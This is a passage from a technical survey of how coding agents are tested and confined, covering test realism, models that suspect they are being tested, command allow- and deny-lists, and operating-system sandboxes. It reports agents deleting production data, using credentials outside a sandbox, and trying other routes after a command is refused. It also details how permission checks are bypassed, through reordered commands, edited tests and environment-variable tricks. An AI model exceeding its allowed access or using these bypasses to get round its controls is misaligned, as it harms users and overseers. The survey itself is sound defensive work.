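An agent that passes all of these tests has shown that it can work safely on a machine built for testing. Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, count the mismatch between research conditions and actual deployment among the field's main gaps. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn that a benchmark can measure success while leaving out real credentials and the people a mistake would affect.

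Credentials are probably the most important thing missing from a simulated computer. In a container without the stray token, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database would have met the same credential error, searched the same kind of files and found nothing. A team could plant a fake token, as Feng and colleagues do, and build a local service that accepts it. But a team can plant only the dangers it knows about, and PocketOS's founder did not know that his token could delete anything. A shared service is even harder to copy, because the harm may depend on what other people are doing with it at the time.

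A disposable machine also has no history, and neither does the agent when a test begins. The agent that wrecked Grigorev's course platform went wrong because of an old state file from a previous computer, and the one that emptied the mirror folder followed links left by earlier work. A new container has no such files or links unless somebody adds them. Test runs are also short compared with a working day. Runs in *V3AST-Bench* averaged 14.7 exchanges between model and tools, more than in the other benchmarks that Feng and colleagues compared. When a conversation gets too long for the model, the harness may replace the earlier part with a summary, which can leave out an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li and colleagues found no benchmark that tests for this, and none that systematically measures how safety changes over extended use.

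Some tasks can't be solved as set, sometimes by accident. In *OpenAgentSafety*, 35–49% of runs failed before the agent reached the dangerous part, often because it could not log in or navigate a website. The true share was probably lower, since the judge tended to mistake minor errors for complete failure. Counting runs that failed early as safe would give the agent credit for getting stuck. In a bug-fix test without a network, an agent that cannot install a missing package might stop and report the problem. Stopping there is good behaviour, but it is weak evidence of what the agent would do on a laptop where the installation works.

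Other tasks are deliberately impossible, to test whether the agent will give up. Feng and colleagues decide beforehand whether each task has a safe solution, and if it has none, they count stopping without harm as the right outcome. Such tasks are worth including, but a team should report them separately, because an agent that stops when it is completely blocked may still take a risky shortcut when one would finish the job.

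The wording of a task can be enough to keep an agent from overstepping during testing. Qu and colleagues wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that one included a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to touch. Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 never overstepped with this paragraph, but did so 17.1% of the time without it. The effect was much smaller, 2.6 percentage points, in the larger and more varied set, so the first result may be close to a worst case. Still, a researcher who types "fix the failing test" includes no such paragraph, so the agent on their laptop will have to work out the boundary for itself. An evaluation that includes the paragraph measures only whether the agent obeys a written boundary.

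A good score on one kind of danger also does not predict a good score on another. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four safety benchmarks and found that the models' rankings were essentially unrelated from one benchmark to the next. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the safest when a user asked for something harmful, but they got the worst possible score on a prompt injection test.

It would be useful to know how much each of these omissions matters. Li and colleagues argue that more realistic tests consistently find more unsafe behaviour, and contrast ToolEmu's 23.9% with rates of 50–86% on tasks with harmless requests in *OpenAgentSafety*. Such an effect is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it, because the two tests used different tasks and models, and the 23.9% is for the safest agent in ToolEmu. A better experiment would put one agent through the same tasks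 in an emulator, a container and a copy of a working computer.

A team can make its test machine more realistic by copying an actual laptop, including its old branches, stray links and half-finished work, and replacing the secrets. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) proposes moving towards real conditions in stages. Testers would first add unreliable tools and uncertainty to the simulator, then move selected scenarios to staging copies of real applications, and finally try limited, monitored work on real systems, with a person approving any action that could have serious consequences.

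### When the model suspects a test

A more realistic machine also helps keep an agent from recognising a test and behaving differently because of it, a problem that has grown as models have improved.

In November 2026 Anthropic reported on tests of its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in a deliberately weakened sandbox. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

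The fall from 39% to 3.1% could mean that the model respects boundaries better, that it recognises a weak sandbox as a test, or both. Opus 5.5 did about as well while voicing suspicion less often, which is mildly reassuring. However, a model can suspect a test without writing it down, so counting these remarks gives only a minimum for how often it does.

An agent that suspects it is being tested may look safer or less safe than it really is. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent may become overcautious if it thinks it is in a safety test, or take more risks to finish the job if it thinks its skill is being tested. A bad score can therefore be as misleading as a good one, although a misleadingly good score is more dangerous when a team is deciding whether to widen an agent's access.

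Feng and colleagues removed benchmark names and hints about the expected answer, which helps, but a machine full of fake credentials and conveniently placed hazards may still look artificial to a capable model. To measure how much this matters, a team could adapt the paired method that Qu and colleagues used for instructions. It would run each task on both an obvious test machine and a convincing copy of a working laptop, then compare the results. A large difference would mean that the clean record depends on the setting. If there were no difference, the model might still have recognized both machines as tests.

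An agent is less likely to suspect a simulation when it sees real files and ordinary work, and it can see them without being able to change anything. Stage 3 is designed to allow this by letting the agent read from the researcher's actual laptop through a restricted action layer.

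## Can a list of permitted actions and commands keep an agent within bounds?

The restricted action layer of Stage 3 sits between the model and the operating system and refuses any request outside a defined set. A team can define a few purpose-made requests, or keep the ordinary shell and check each command against a list. Either approach can keep an agent within bounds if every permitted action has a limited effect. But some of the most common commands in software development, such as the one that runs the tests, can have unlimited effects.

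### Narrow requests and a raw shell

A narrow request has a name and a few arguments of fixed types. "Read this file" takes a path, and "run the test suite" may take no arguments. A request to read a file can only read, whatever path the model writes. Before allowing it, the layer can follow any links to find where the path leads, then check that the file is inside the repository and is not a stored key.

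A shell request's only argument is a line of text, which is itself a small program. It can contain variables, combine several commands and start any program on the machine. The permission layer must work out what the line will do before deciding whether to allow it, and no checker can do that reliably for every program.

Coding agents differ widely in how much they rely on the shell. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven of them. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines of code and sends every action through one shell call. Claude Code has 43 typed tools, including a shell, each with its own validation and permission check. Mini-SWE-Agent scores in the same range as far larger systems on a standard benchmark of bug fixes, though with different models. A capable model apparently needs little more than a shell, so the main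 reason to use typed tools is to control what the agent does.

A typed request limits an agent only as much as the code that carries it out. Plaskett points out that sandboxes typically cover the shell tool but not always the others. A file-reading tool that runs inside the harness has the harness's own access, so the tool itself must refuse requests for files the agent shouldn't read. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) sets out rules for harnesses and checks Crewroom, a desktop harness that Joshi built, against them. Crewroom failed the rule that stored login keys must stay hidden from every tool, including file tools that run inside the harness.

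### From request to action

Wang and Sengupta (2026), in *From Translation to Superset*, who translated Codex from one programming language to another, describe a policy check, an approval check and execution in a sandbox. With parsing at the start and logging at the end, a request goes through five steps:

1. The layer parses the model's text into a request name and arguments. It rejects unknown names and malformed arguments, and works out the full form of each path.
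2. It compares the request with the policy, which permits it, refuses it or calls for approval.
3. If the policy calls for approval, the layer holds the request until a person or an automated reviewer answers.
4. It carries out the request, preferably in a sandbox, and captures the result.
5. It records the request, the decision and the result, and returns the result to the model.

In the bug-fix example, a request to read the failing test is allowed, but a request to read the researcher's login keys is blocked at step 2, and the model receives a refusal instead of the file.

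The layer that enforces the list has to interpret a request the same way when it checks the request and when it carries it out. It can do this by parsing a path and then opening exactly that path. But if it checks a command and then passes the original text to a shell, the shell parses the text again and may interpret it differently, so the command that runs may not be the one that was checked.

Rules can also conflict. Claude Code looks first for a rule that refuses the request, then for one that requires approval, then for one that permits it. It applies the first match, however specific the others are. As *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains, a rule that refuses every command for Amazon's cloud therefore also refuses a harmless listing command that another rule permits. To permit only a few of a program's functions, a team has to leave the others unlisted instead of refusing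 the whole program. Joshi also wants the layer to check for refusals before it consults the current mode, any add-on or a reviewer, so that none of these can decide first. Crewroom did not follow this rule either, which suggests that even someone who has written the rule down can easily get it wrong.

The agent must not be able to edit the policy. Codex keeps its settings folder read-only even when that folder is inside the workspace. Joshi likewise recommends that when a user clicks "always allow", the harness should show what the permission covers before saving it, and save it only where the model cannot write.

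The wording of a refusal may also matter. Joshi argues that a bare "denied" encourages the model to retry or look for a workaround, and recommends a message that identifies who or what refused and states that the action did not happen. Joshi still considers it an open question whether such a message stops models from trying other spellings of the same command.

Logging at this level captures context that the operating system's own logs miss, since those record that a process started or a file changed, but not why. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes exporting users' prompts, approval decisions and tool results from Codex so that OpenAI's security team can compare an unusual action with what the user asked for.

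### Three tiers of access

Most products group policies into tiers, though a team could write a separate one for every request. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes three tiers for Codex. In the read-only tier, the agent can read files and answer questions, but needs approval to edit a file, run a command or use the network. In the sandbox-edit tier, which Codex calls "workspace-write", it can edit files and run commands in the workspace, but needs approval for anything else. The network is off by default in this tier. Full access removes both the sandbox and the approvals. The settings OpenAI has published from its own use of Codex permit only the first two tiers.

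The steps of the bug fix fall into these tiers as follows.

| Step | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the test and the code | Read-only | The step changes nothing |
| Edit the code | Sandbox-edit | The change stays in the workspace |
| Run the tests | Sandbox-edit | The tests start programs and may write files |
| Install the missing package | Sandbox-edit with an approved exception, or full access | The step needs a network and may run a stranger's code |
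| Push the branch | Sandbox-edit with an approved exception, or full access | The step needs a network and a credential, and changes another system |

Saving the fix as a commit also needs an exception, even though the second tier allows other changes in the same folder, because Codex makes the repository's Git directory read-only. That directory can hold scripts that Git later runs automatically, perhaps outside the sandbox, so write access to it could let the agent run commands.

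Full access makes most sense on a disposable machine, as at Stage 2. OpenAI suggests it for containers that already provide isolation, but warns that a malicious project could still steal anything inside the container, including Codex credentials. On the researcher's laptop, needing the network for one step is a poor reason to select full access, because that tier also removes the limits on every other step.

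### How a prefix rule matches

A list of commands can set finer limits than a tier. An allow-list names the permitted commands, and any other command needs somebody's approval to run. A deny-list names the forbidden commands and lets everything else run. Both will have gaps, but a command missing from an allow-list causes an interruption, while one missing from a deny-list runs.

OpenAI published two of the rules it uses for Codex. The first permits commands that begin with "gh pr view" or "gh pr list", where "gh" is GitHub's command-line program and "pr" stands for pull request. This is a prefix rule, so Codex checks only the opening words, and any words may follow them.

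| Command | Does the rule match? |
|---|---|
| `gh pr list` | Yes |
| `gh pr view 7888` | Yes |
| `gh pr view --repo openai/codex` | Yes, because the extra words come after the prefix |
| `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888` | No, because "view" is not the third word |
| `gh pr merge 7888` | No, because "merge" is not among the permitted words |

The fourth command only views a pull request, as the second does, but its words are in a different order. *Codex CLI Rules Engine* (2026) gives it as an example of a command that a prefix rule does not match. With an allow-list, the user then gets an unnecessary prompt, but the same literal matching on a deny-list would let a forbidden command run whenever its words came in an unexpected order.

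OpenAI's second rule permits three commands that inspect a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run containers. The commands only read data, but one of them can retrieve passwords stored in Kubernetes if the engineer's account has permission to read them. A prefix rule doesn't limit what follows the prefix, so its author has to consider every way of completing the command.

Each Codex rule specifies one of three decisions: allow, prompt or forbid. If several rules match, the strictest decision applies. According to OpenAI's rules documentation, "allow" means that the command runs outside the sandbox without a prompt, so each such rule exempts the commands it matches from the sandbox's restrictions. By default, a command that matches no rule can run inside the sandbox, and Codex prompts the user if the command needs to run outside it. A stricter setting automatically runs only read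 operations that Codex classifies as safe, and prompts the user about the rest.

The person writing a rule can include examples of commands that it should and should not match. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex tests these examples when it loads the rule file, so a mistyped rule fails before an agent can use it. The tests check only whether the rule matches the intended text, not whether the matched command is safe.

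Users create many rules by choosing "always allow" when they are tired of answering the same prompt. The harness then determines whether the rule covers the exact command, every command with the same opening words, or the entire tool. OpenCode, an open-source agent, uses a dictionary of about 130 entries to set how many opening words must match. Always allowing one Git commit, for example, permits all later commits but not every Git command. According to the code, a language model generated the dictionary, so a permission's scope may depend on a model's prediction of which words matter.

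### What deny-lists leave out

Deny-lists are easy to start, since most people can name a few commands they never want an agent to run. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) measured how well such lists work. They collected 1,709 deny-lists containing 13,332 rules from GitHub projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. They then searched a standard Linux installation for other commands that could do what each list was meant to prevent. A language model proposed candidates, and a program ran each one in a sandbox to check whether it worked.

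The study covered seven operations on files: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions and changing ownership. For each operation, Chen and Lin calculated

incomplete rate = (lists that block one way of doing it but leave another open) ÷ (all lists that block at least one way).

The rates ranged from 69.0% to 98.6%, depending on the operation. Popular projects sometimes did better, but even among those with at least 1,000 GitHub stars, every operation had a rate of at least 44.4%.

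The people who wrote the lists tended to miss rarely used commands. They also missed commands with several functions, probably because they wanted to keep some of those functions available. The median command that could do several of the seven operations got past 664 lists, compared with 281 for the median command that could do only one. The writers could have found many of the commands they missed by checking the documentation, since bypasses were far more common among commands whose short help pages mention the operation.

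To block file reading completely, a list would need 217 more commands on average, and the next software installation could add another. Finding a gap takes much less work than closing them all. Chen and Lin's evaluation of all the lists took three hours and cost $25 in model use.

These rates may overstate how often a list fails to do what its author intended. Chen and Lin inferred each list's purpose from its rules, so an author who forbids one sweeping form of deletion would count as trying to prevent all deletion, even if they were happy for the agent to remove single files. The rates may also miss some failures, because the search found only the bypasses that a model thought of and left out the network. A single bypass is enough to defeat a list that protects a secret from an attacker, but a list meant to catch slips can do some good by blocking the most common command.

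### Why permission to run the tests is permission to run anything

An allow-list blocks any command its author forgot to consider, but it can still permit a command that does more than the author intended. Suppose the researcher lets the agent only edit files in the repository and run the test runner, which is about the least it needs to fix a bug. The agent can edit a test so that it deletes a folder or copies a key, then run the tests. The allow-list permits both steps because the agent may edit files and the command to run the tests hasn't changed.

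An agent that can both edit files and run the repository's tests can run any code it can write, with whatever access the test process has. This doesn't require a flaw in the test runner, whose job is to execute the code in the repository. With only permission to edit, the agent could leave harmful code for someone else to run but couldn't run it itself, and with only permission to run the tests, it could execute only code that was already there.

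An agent that can edit code and run its tests can execute code it has written, even if the test files are read-only, because the tests call the code that the agent is supposed to repair. Replacing the shell with a typed request to "run the test suite" does not prevent this, since the request starts the same program on the same files. A person could read every edit before each test run, but the agent might run the tests twenty times in an hour. Build tools, package managers that run a project's scripts, and interpreters for languages such as Python have the same weakness.

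Anthropic has built a partial remedy into Claude Code. In auto mode, it uses a built-in list of interpreters, shells and script runners. Chen and Lin found that a user's own allow rules cannot silently approve commands on this list. Those commands go to the second model for review instead. But the list covers only known dangers, and Chen and Lin found that it omitted at least one widely installed program that can run arbitrary code. They reported the gap to Anthropic.

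In Codex, a rule allowing the test command would be worse than no rule. It would let the tests, and any code the agent had put in them, run outside the sandbox without a prompt, whereas without the rule they can run inside it. Even routine commands are therefore poor candidates for an "allow" rule if they execute the project's own code.

### Commands that do more than they show

Test runners are only the most obvious programs that start others. Some commands run another command given as an argument, so a check of only the first word misses the second command. Others start a helper program named in a configuration file. Joshi notes that even `git status` can do this if the repository is configured that way. Joshi counts a status command as a read only if four conditions hold, including that no option in the command redirects Git to another folder or configuration. Codex's stricter setting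 similarly requires approval for Git commands with options that override the configuration. Plaskett reports that many of the flaws researchers have found in coding agents let an attacker use supposedly read-only tools to write files or execute code.

A checker can also misread the command. Before running a line, a shell removes quotation marks, fills in variables and carries out any commands nested inside. A checker that searches the original text for forbidden words therefore inspects something different from what will run, as the security company Adversa AI explains in *GuardFall*. The company compared eleven open-source agents in June 2026, and only one, Continue, passed, according to Paganini (2026) in *GuardFall Flaw Hits 10 of 11 Popular Open-Source AI Agents*.

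That headline combines different kinds of failure. According to *GuardFall and ShellSieve*, three of the ten agents had no automatic check on commands, and two relied on a sandbox that the user could switch off. The other five had a check, but it missed at least some of the test commands. Five of the six agents that checked commands therefore failed, which is still a bad result, but it does not show that ten separate deny-lists broke. The sixth, Continue, analyzed the structure of each command and of any commands nested inside it.

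Joshi recommends that the checker use separate readings to permit and refuse commands, because a single reading cannot do both well. To permit a command, it should use a strict reading, which accepts only a small set of forms that the checker interprets exactly as the shell does. To refuse one, it should use a broad reading that catches anything that might be dangerous. The strict reading leads to more prompts about odd but harmless commands. Crewroom did not fully follow this rule either.

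Even when the checker reads a command correctly, a setting can change what the command does. The flaw CVE-2026-22708 made this possible in Cursor, where users could let the agent run commands on an allow-list without asking. Before version 2.3, some commands built into the shell ran without approval even when they weren't on the list, according to *CVE-2026-22708 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database. Those commands could change environment variables, the named settings that programs read when they start. An attacker who got instructions into something the agent read could make it change a setting, so that a trusted command behaved differently when it ran later.

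A developer could therefore look at an accurate prompt, approve a harmless command and run the attacker's code. Pillar Security, whose researchers found the flaw, reported that it could be exploited even when the allow-list was empty (Lisichkin, 2026, *The Agent Security Paradox*). GitHub rated its severity as high, at 7.2 out of 10. The public record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708*, includes a US government assessment from 14 January 2026, the day of publication. The assessment listed no known exploitation but rated the technical impact as "total".

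Pillar reported the flaw in August 2025 and Cursor released the fix in January, according to an article by Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents. Cursor now asks for approval whenever its parser cannot classify a command. This applies default refusal to the shell's own commands as well as to programs on disk. In its documentation, Cursor describes the allow-list as best-effort and warns that bypasses are possible.

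The fix closed the routes Pillar demonstrated, but a command's effect will always depend on more than its text. A harness can start each permitted command with a fixed set of environment variables, but it cannot freeze the project's configuration files if the agent's job includes editing them. In the bug-fixing task, the test may well be failing because of a wrong setting in one of those files.

### What lists are still good for

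Some developers conclude that command lists do more harm than good. The maker of Pi, a minimal open-source agent, ships it without a sandbox or command approvals, arguing that partial protection "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". According to Docker, Pillar wants the industry to abandon allow-lists and let agents run any command inside an isolated environment. Docker would benefit from that change, but Cursor's own warning supports the point that a list of commands cannot serve as the security boundary.

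Trusting a list too much is most dangerous when the list is the only protection. OpenCode permits most actions inside the project by default and does not isolate the agent from the operating system, so its users depend heavily on their rules. A mistake in the list matters much less if a sandbox limits the damage, unless the mistaken rule lets a command run outside the sandbox.

Inside such a boundary, lists can prevent ordinary mistakes. An agent that has misunderstood its task will often use the standard command, because it usually isn't trying to hide anything. Blocking Terraform's "destroy" command would have saved Grigorev's course platform, but requiring approval for it might not have, because Grigorev knew about the command and let it run.

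Lists work less well when an agent persists in trying to finish its task. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database sent its request directly to the hosting company's API, so a rule against the company's command-line tool would not have stopped it. If a deny rule blocks one route, an overeager agent may try another. The team should treat repeated refusals in the log as a sign that this is happening.

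Allow-lists also reduce the number of approval prompts. A developer who has to approve every directory listing will soon stop reading the requests, so permitting routine reads leaves more attention for installations and deletions. OpenAI gives a similar reason for its Codex rules, which let engineers do common tasks without interruption while blocking specific dangerous commands or requiring approval for them.

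A written list also records what the team meant to permit. Each of OpenAI's published rules includes a sentence justifying it, for example that the rule allows read-only inspection of pull requests. Colleagues can review that sentence, and if someone later widens the rule to permit merging, they can easily see that the two no longer match. A developer who clicks "always allow" leaves no such explanation.

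### When a layer without a shell is enough

Many jobs, such as searching a repository, explaining code or reviewing a proposed change, do not require the agent to run anything. The agent that sorted Cline's bug reports, for example, could have done its job with two requests, one to read an issue and one to apply a label from a fixed set.

A narrow layer is enough if none of its requests can run code the agent can influence, and if the layer treats arguments as data, checks where paths really lead, keeps secrets out of reach and protects its own settings. It limits what the agent can directly cause to the effects of a few requests, which a team can list in full. It cannot stop injected text from misleading the agent or the agent from giving bad advice.

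In Claude Code, a rule that refuses the shell tool by name hides it from the model, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, whereas a rule against particular shell commands leaves the tool available. OpenCode has a similar feature. But in the planning mode of Google's Gemini CLI, the model can see every tool and use only the read-only ones. With any of these methods, a team also has to check the remaining tools, because an add-on or a connected service may start programs of its own.

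In the bug fix, a Stage 3 agent allowed three kinds of request (list a folder, search the code and read a file) can find the fault and write a correction for the researcher to apply. The team could add a fourth kind, which copies the repository to a disposable machine with no network access, applies the correction, runs the tests and returns the output. The agent would then see whether its correction worked, and any harmful code in the tests would run on a machine that the team is about to delete. For a small repository, this might take little longer than running the tests on the laptop.

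The arrangement becomes awkward when the project is too large to copy for every attempt, or when the tests depend on something that exists only on the laptop. The agent then has to run its own code on the host, as it does at Stage 4. The command's name is then a poor guide to what it will do, so the operating system has to limit what the running process can reach.

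## How does the operating system confine a command while it runs?

The kernel can limit what a command does without knowing its text. A program has to go through the kernel to delete a file, whether the deletion comes from a line the model wrote, a test it edited or a stranger's installation script. If the policy makes the file's folder read-only, the kernel blocks the deletion in all three cases.

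The restrictions must be in place before the command starts, so a program outside the sandbox, usually part of the harness, sets them up and then starts the command inside. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes this order for the company's own confinement tool. Child processes inherit the restrictions, much as they inherit user IDs. If a test runner starts a shell and the shell starts a Python script, the script has the same limits as the test runner. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists Git, package managers and test runners among the programs that inherit Codex's limits.

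An agent with permission to run the tests can still run any code it can write, but that code can now access only what the policy allows.

To an agent, a limit imposed by the operating system looks like an ordinary error. *Permission Denied* (2026) describes a framework that adds such limits to existing coding benchmarks and measures how they affect an agent's success and costs. The agent isn't told about the limits, so a blocked write fails as it would on a badly configured machine. The agent can't avoid the failure by starting another process, but it may waste time trying to fix what looks like a fault.

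### Restrictions under the host's own kernel

A Linux namespace gives the processes in it their own view of one part of the system, such as the files, the running processes, the user accounts or the network. A command in a new network namespace has no connection to the outside unless somebody sets one up. A command in its own process namespace cannot see or stop the researcher's other programs.

Bubblewrap is a small Linux program that creates namespaces without administrator rights. The harness gives it a list of folders to mount, or make available, inside the sandbox. Harnesses commonly mount the whole disk read-only, then mount the workspace on top as writable. Codex does this on Linux, as Barbaste and colleagues found in its source code, and also gives each command separate process, user and network namespaces.

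Landlock, another part of the Linux kernel, leaves the files visible but blocks a process from opening them. A process uses it to give up access to everything except a list of paths, and neither that process nor its children can get the access back. NVIDIA points out that Landlock's rules still apply to a process that has escaped its container's namespaces, which is a good reason to use Landlock and namespaces together.

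A seccomp filter limits which system calls, or requests to the Linux kernel, a process can make. For example, it can block calls that change a process's privileges, but it cannot allow access to one file while blocking access to another. Claude Code has an optional seccomp filter that blocks Unix domain sockets, which are local channels through which programs on one machine communicate. Without the filter, a sandboxed command may be able to use a background service to do something it cannot do itself.

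On macOS, Seatbelt provides much of this confinement. The harness starts the command with a profile that lists permitted and forbidden operations on files, network connections and system services, and the kernel enforces it. A profile can either forbid or permit everything it doesn't list. Permitting everything unlisted has the same weakness as any deny-list.

These mechanisms add little overhead, but a confined command still uses the host's kernel, so it may be able to escape through a kernel bug. Containers have the same weakness. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), which proposes a design for running agents on clusters, therefore recommends stronger isolation than a standard container for agents that execute generated code.

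### Putting another kernel in between

gVisor is an ordinary program that does the job of a kernel. It receives the sandboxed command's system calls and handles them itself, making a much smaller range of calls to the host. This slows down work that makes many system calls, such as a test suite that opens thousands of small files.

A virtual machine runs a complete second kernel, which the processor's virtualisation features help keep separate from the host. MicroVMs, such as Firecracker's, start quickly and have a minimal kernel and few simulated devices. Kata Containers packages small virtual machines so that container tools can manage them. Docker's sandboxes for coding agents give each agent its own microVM, according to Docker's *Isolation layers*.

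Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, measured five sandbox products on one Linux server, all with default settings. Daytona, which used ordinary containers, shared the host's kernel and so reported the same kernel version. A seccomp filter limited the gVisor process to 84 kinds of system call on the host, and another limited Firecracker, as used by the product E2B, to 55.

They also counted how many of 14 kernel features with a history of exploits each product left reachable. gVisor left 5 and E2B left 7. Daytona and a microVM product called Microsandbox each left 11, and another microVM product, Arrakis, left 12. Arrakis is not necessarily weaker than a container, because a reachable feature may have no exploitable bug, and an attacker who takes over a guest kernel still has to get through the hypervisor. But microVM products differ a great deal, including in how quickly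 they adopt security fixes. Arrakis was still using a hypervisor version it had adopted in February 2025, and the default version of Firecracker for people hosting E2B themselves had not changed for 399 days.

| Mechanism | What it restricts | What enforces it | What stays shared with the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namespaces, set up by bubblewrap | Which files, processes and network connections a command can see | The Linux kernel | The kernel and every mounted folder |
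| Landlock | Which files a process can open or change, and in recent versions some network connections | The Linux kernel | The kernel and the permitted files |
| seccomp | Which kinds of system call a process can make | The Linux kernel | The kernel, for permitted calls, and all files |
| Seatbelt | Files, network connections and system services | The macOS kernel | The kernel and whatever the profile permits |
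| gVisor | Direct contact with the host's kernel | A substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program | The host's kernel, for a small set of calls, and mounted folders |
| Virtual machine or microVM | Direct contact with the host's kernel | The hypervisor and the processor | The hypervisor, the hardware and mounted folders |

Anthropic rates the isolation of gVisor and virtual machines as excellent with correct setup, its own operating-system sandbox as good, and containers as dependent on their setup. Prasakis notes that Seatbelt and containers both share the host's kernel, but Seatbelt enforces a specific policy. Which of the two is safer, according to Prasakis, depends on the attack a team expects, so the order is less clear than Anthropic's ratings suggest.

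### The bug fix under a write policy

Suppose the researcher runs the agent at Stage 4 under this policy. Commands can read the whole disk except folders that hold keys. They can write only in the workspace and a temporary folder, and within the workspace, the Git directory and the settings files of the editor and the harness are read-only. Commands have no network access.

| Step | What happens |
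|---|---|
| Read the test and the code | The reads succeed; an attempt to read a stored key fails |
| Install the missing package | The download fails until someone approves an exception; after that, the installation script can still write only in the permitted folders |
| Edit the code | The edit succeeds |
| Run the tests | The tests run, but a clean-up step that follows a link out of the workspace gets an error instead of deleting the files there |
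| Commit and push the branch | Both fail, the commit because the Git directory is read-only and the push because there is no network |

In the container test with the same hazard, the clean-up step deleted a folder of decoys. Here the kernel checks the link's target, so the files survive even if neither the model nor the researcher knew about the link. The tests could still delete everything writable in the workspace, including uncommitted edits.

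Sandboxes often let commands read keys by default, so a team has to add that restriction itself. Sandboxed commands in Claude Code can normally read almost every file on the computer, including those in the usual folders for cloud credentials and login keys. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* recommends adding those folders to the list of locations that commands can't read.

Some ordinary tools fail under this policy. Many package managers write to a shared cache in the user's home folder, outside the workspace. The researcher could exclude the package manager from the sandbox, but then every installation script would run unconfined. Permitting writes to the cache folder alone is safer, provided no program outside the sandbox runs files from it.

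Products differ in how they protect the Git directory. The code editor Zed makes it read-only, as Codex does, and does not let the agent request an exception. This prevents commands from adding hidden scripts or deleting the project's committed history. When Claude Code works in a linked copy of a repository, it can write to the main repository's Git directory, except for the scripts and the configuration. This lets the agent commit its work, but its commands can also damage the history.

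*Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes another arrangement, in which the sandbox mounts the developer's repository read-only and the agent works on a clone of it. The agent can commit freely to the clone but cannot write to the original. The developer can then fetch the finished branch from the clone, which copies commits but not Git's scripts or configuration. Those commits include any changes the agent made to tests and build files, so the developer still needs to review them.

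### What current agents leave outside

Only three of the eleven agents that Barbaste and colleagues studied in July 2026 came with an operating-system sandbox. Users can run the others inside a container or virtual machine, but must set it up themselves.

| Agent | Operating-system sandbox included | Other controls on actions |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Yes: bubblewrap on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS, restricted processes on Windows | Command rules, an automated reviewer, user approval |
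| Gemini CLI | Yes, on several platforms | Policies for files and network hosts, four approval modes |
| Claude Code | Optional: bubblewrap on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS | Permission rules, an automated reviewer, user approval |
| Hermes | No, but it can send commands to containers and other execution environments | A fixed list of forbidden commands, scans for injected text |
| OpenCode | No | Permission rules based on the structure of each command |
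| Mistral Vibe | No | Permissions for each tool, user approval |
| OpenHands | No | Programs and models that rate the risk of each action |
| OpenClaw | No | Access scopes, approval for some actions |
| Pi | No | A check that the user trusts the project's add-ons and settings |
| Aider | No | Optional confirmation |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | No | Limits on steps, cost and time |

Size does not explain which systems lack a sandbox. Hermes is one of the largest systems in the study, and its developers put their effort into detecting injected instructions instead of building one. A small team might reasonably lack the time, though, since existing sandboxes run to thousands of lines of code.

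An agent's sandbox does not cover everything the agent does. In Claude Code, it covers shell commands and the processes they start. The tools that read and edit files follow permission rules instead, and when the agent controls the screen, it uses the researcher's actual desktop. Sandboxed commands also inherit the harness's environment variables, including any that hold passwords. The user can turn on a setting that removes the best-known of these.

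Claude Code can also fall back to running commands without confinement. If bubblewrap is missing on a Linux machine, it shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed. If the sandbox causes a command to fail, the model can retry it outside the sandbox, subject to approval under the usual permission rules. An organisation can switch off both fallbacks, but it cannot stop a developer from adding to the list of commands that always run outside the sandbox. People who need Docker's command-line program are likely to add it to that list because it does not work inside the sandbox. Once outside, it can start containers with access to the host's files.

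By default, Codex runs both spawned commands and built-in file operations inside the sandbox. The main exceptions are commands that match an "allow" rule and those the user approves. OpenAI generally prefers such narrow exceptions to widening the sandbox for every command.

The Zed editor, which is not among the eleven, has sandboxed its agent's terminal and web-fetching tools by default since version 1.14. The sandbox does not cover the agent's editing tool or other companies' agents that run inside the editor. It also does not cover language servers, which analyse code as a developer types, or the terminal where the developer runs the finished program.

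### The 0-to-4 strength scale

"Sandboxed" can mean many things, so SharedContext's *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* scores how firmly a product enforces each of seven kinds of control, including isolation, resource limits, network access and logging.

| Score | Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing enforces a limit | A command running under the user's ordinary account |
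| 1 | Cooperative | The confined process can ignore or undo the limit | A list of forbidden commands |
| 2 | Software-enforced | The process cannot get round the limit from inside, but the operator can change it from outside | An ordinary container |
| 3 | Kernel-enforced | The kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can weaken it during the session | Landlock, seccomp or Seatbelt |
| 4 | Structural | The thing to protect does not exist inside the sandbox | A microVM for isolation, or no network device |

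The difference between 1 and 2 is the most useful part of the scale because products often advertise cooperative limits as if they were enforced. A sentence in a project file telling the agent to leave the production folder alone scores 1 at best. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, the most common cause of losing control of an agent is mistaking such advice for enforced controls.

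The scoring rules can be too coarse. A control scores at most 1 if there is a way to bypass its restrictions. Read literally, this rule would give Claude Code's default sandbox the same score as a setting that programs can ignore, even though a command normally needs the user's approval to leave the sandbox. The same sandbox would score 3 with that bypass turned off. SharedContext scores a product's strongest configuration and notes a weaker default separately, so a team has to check which configuration it is running.

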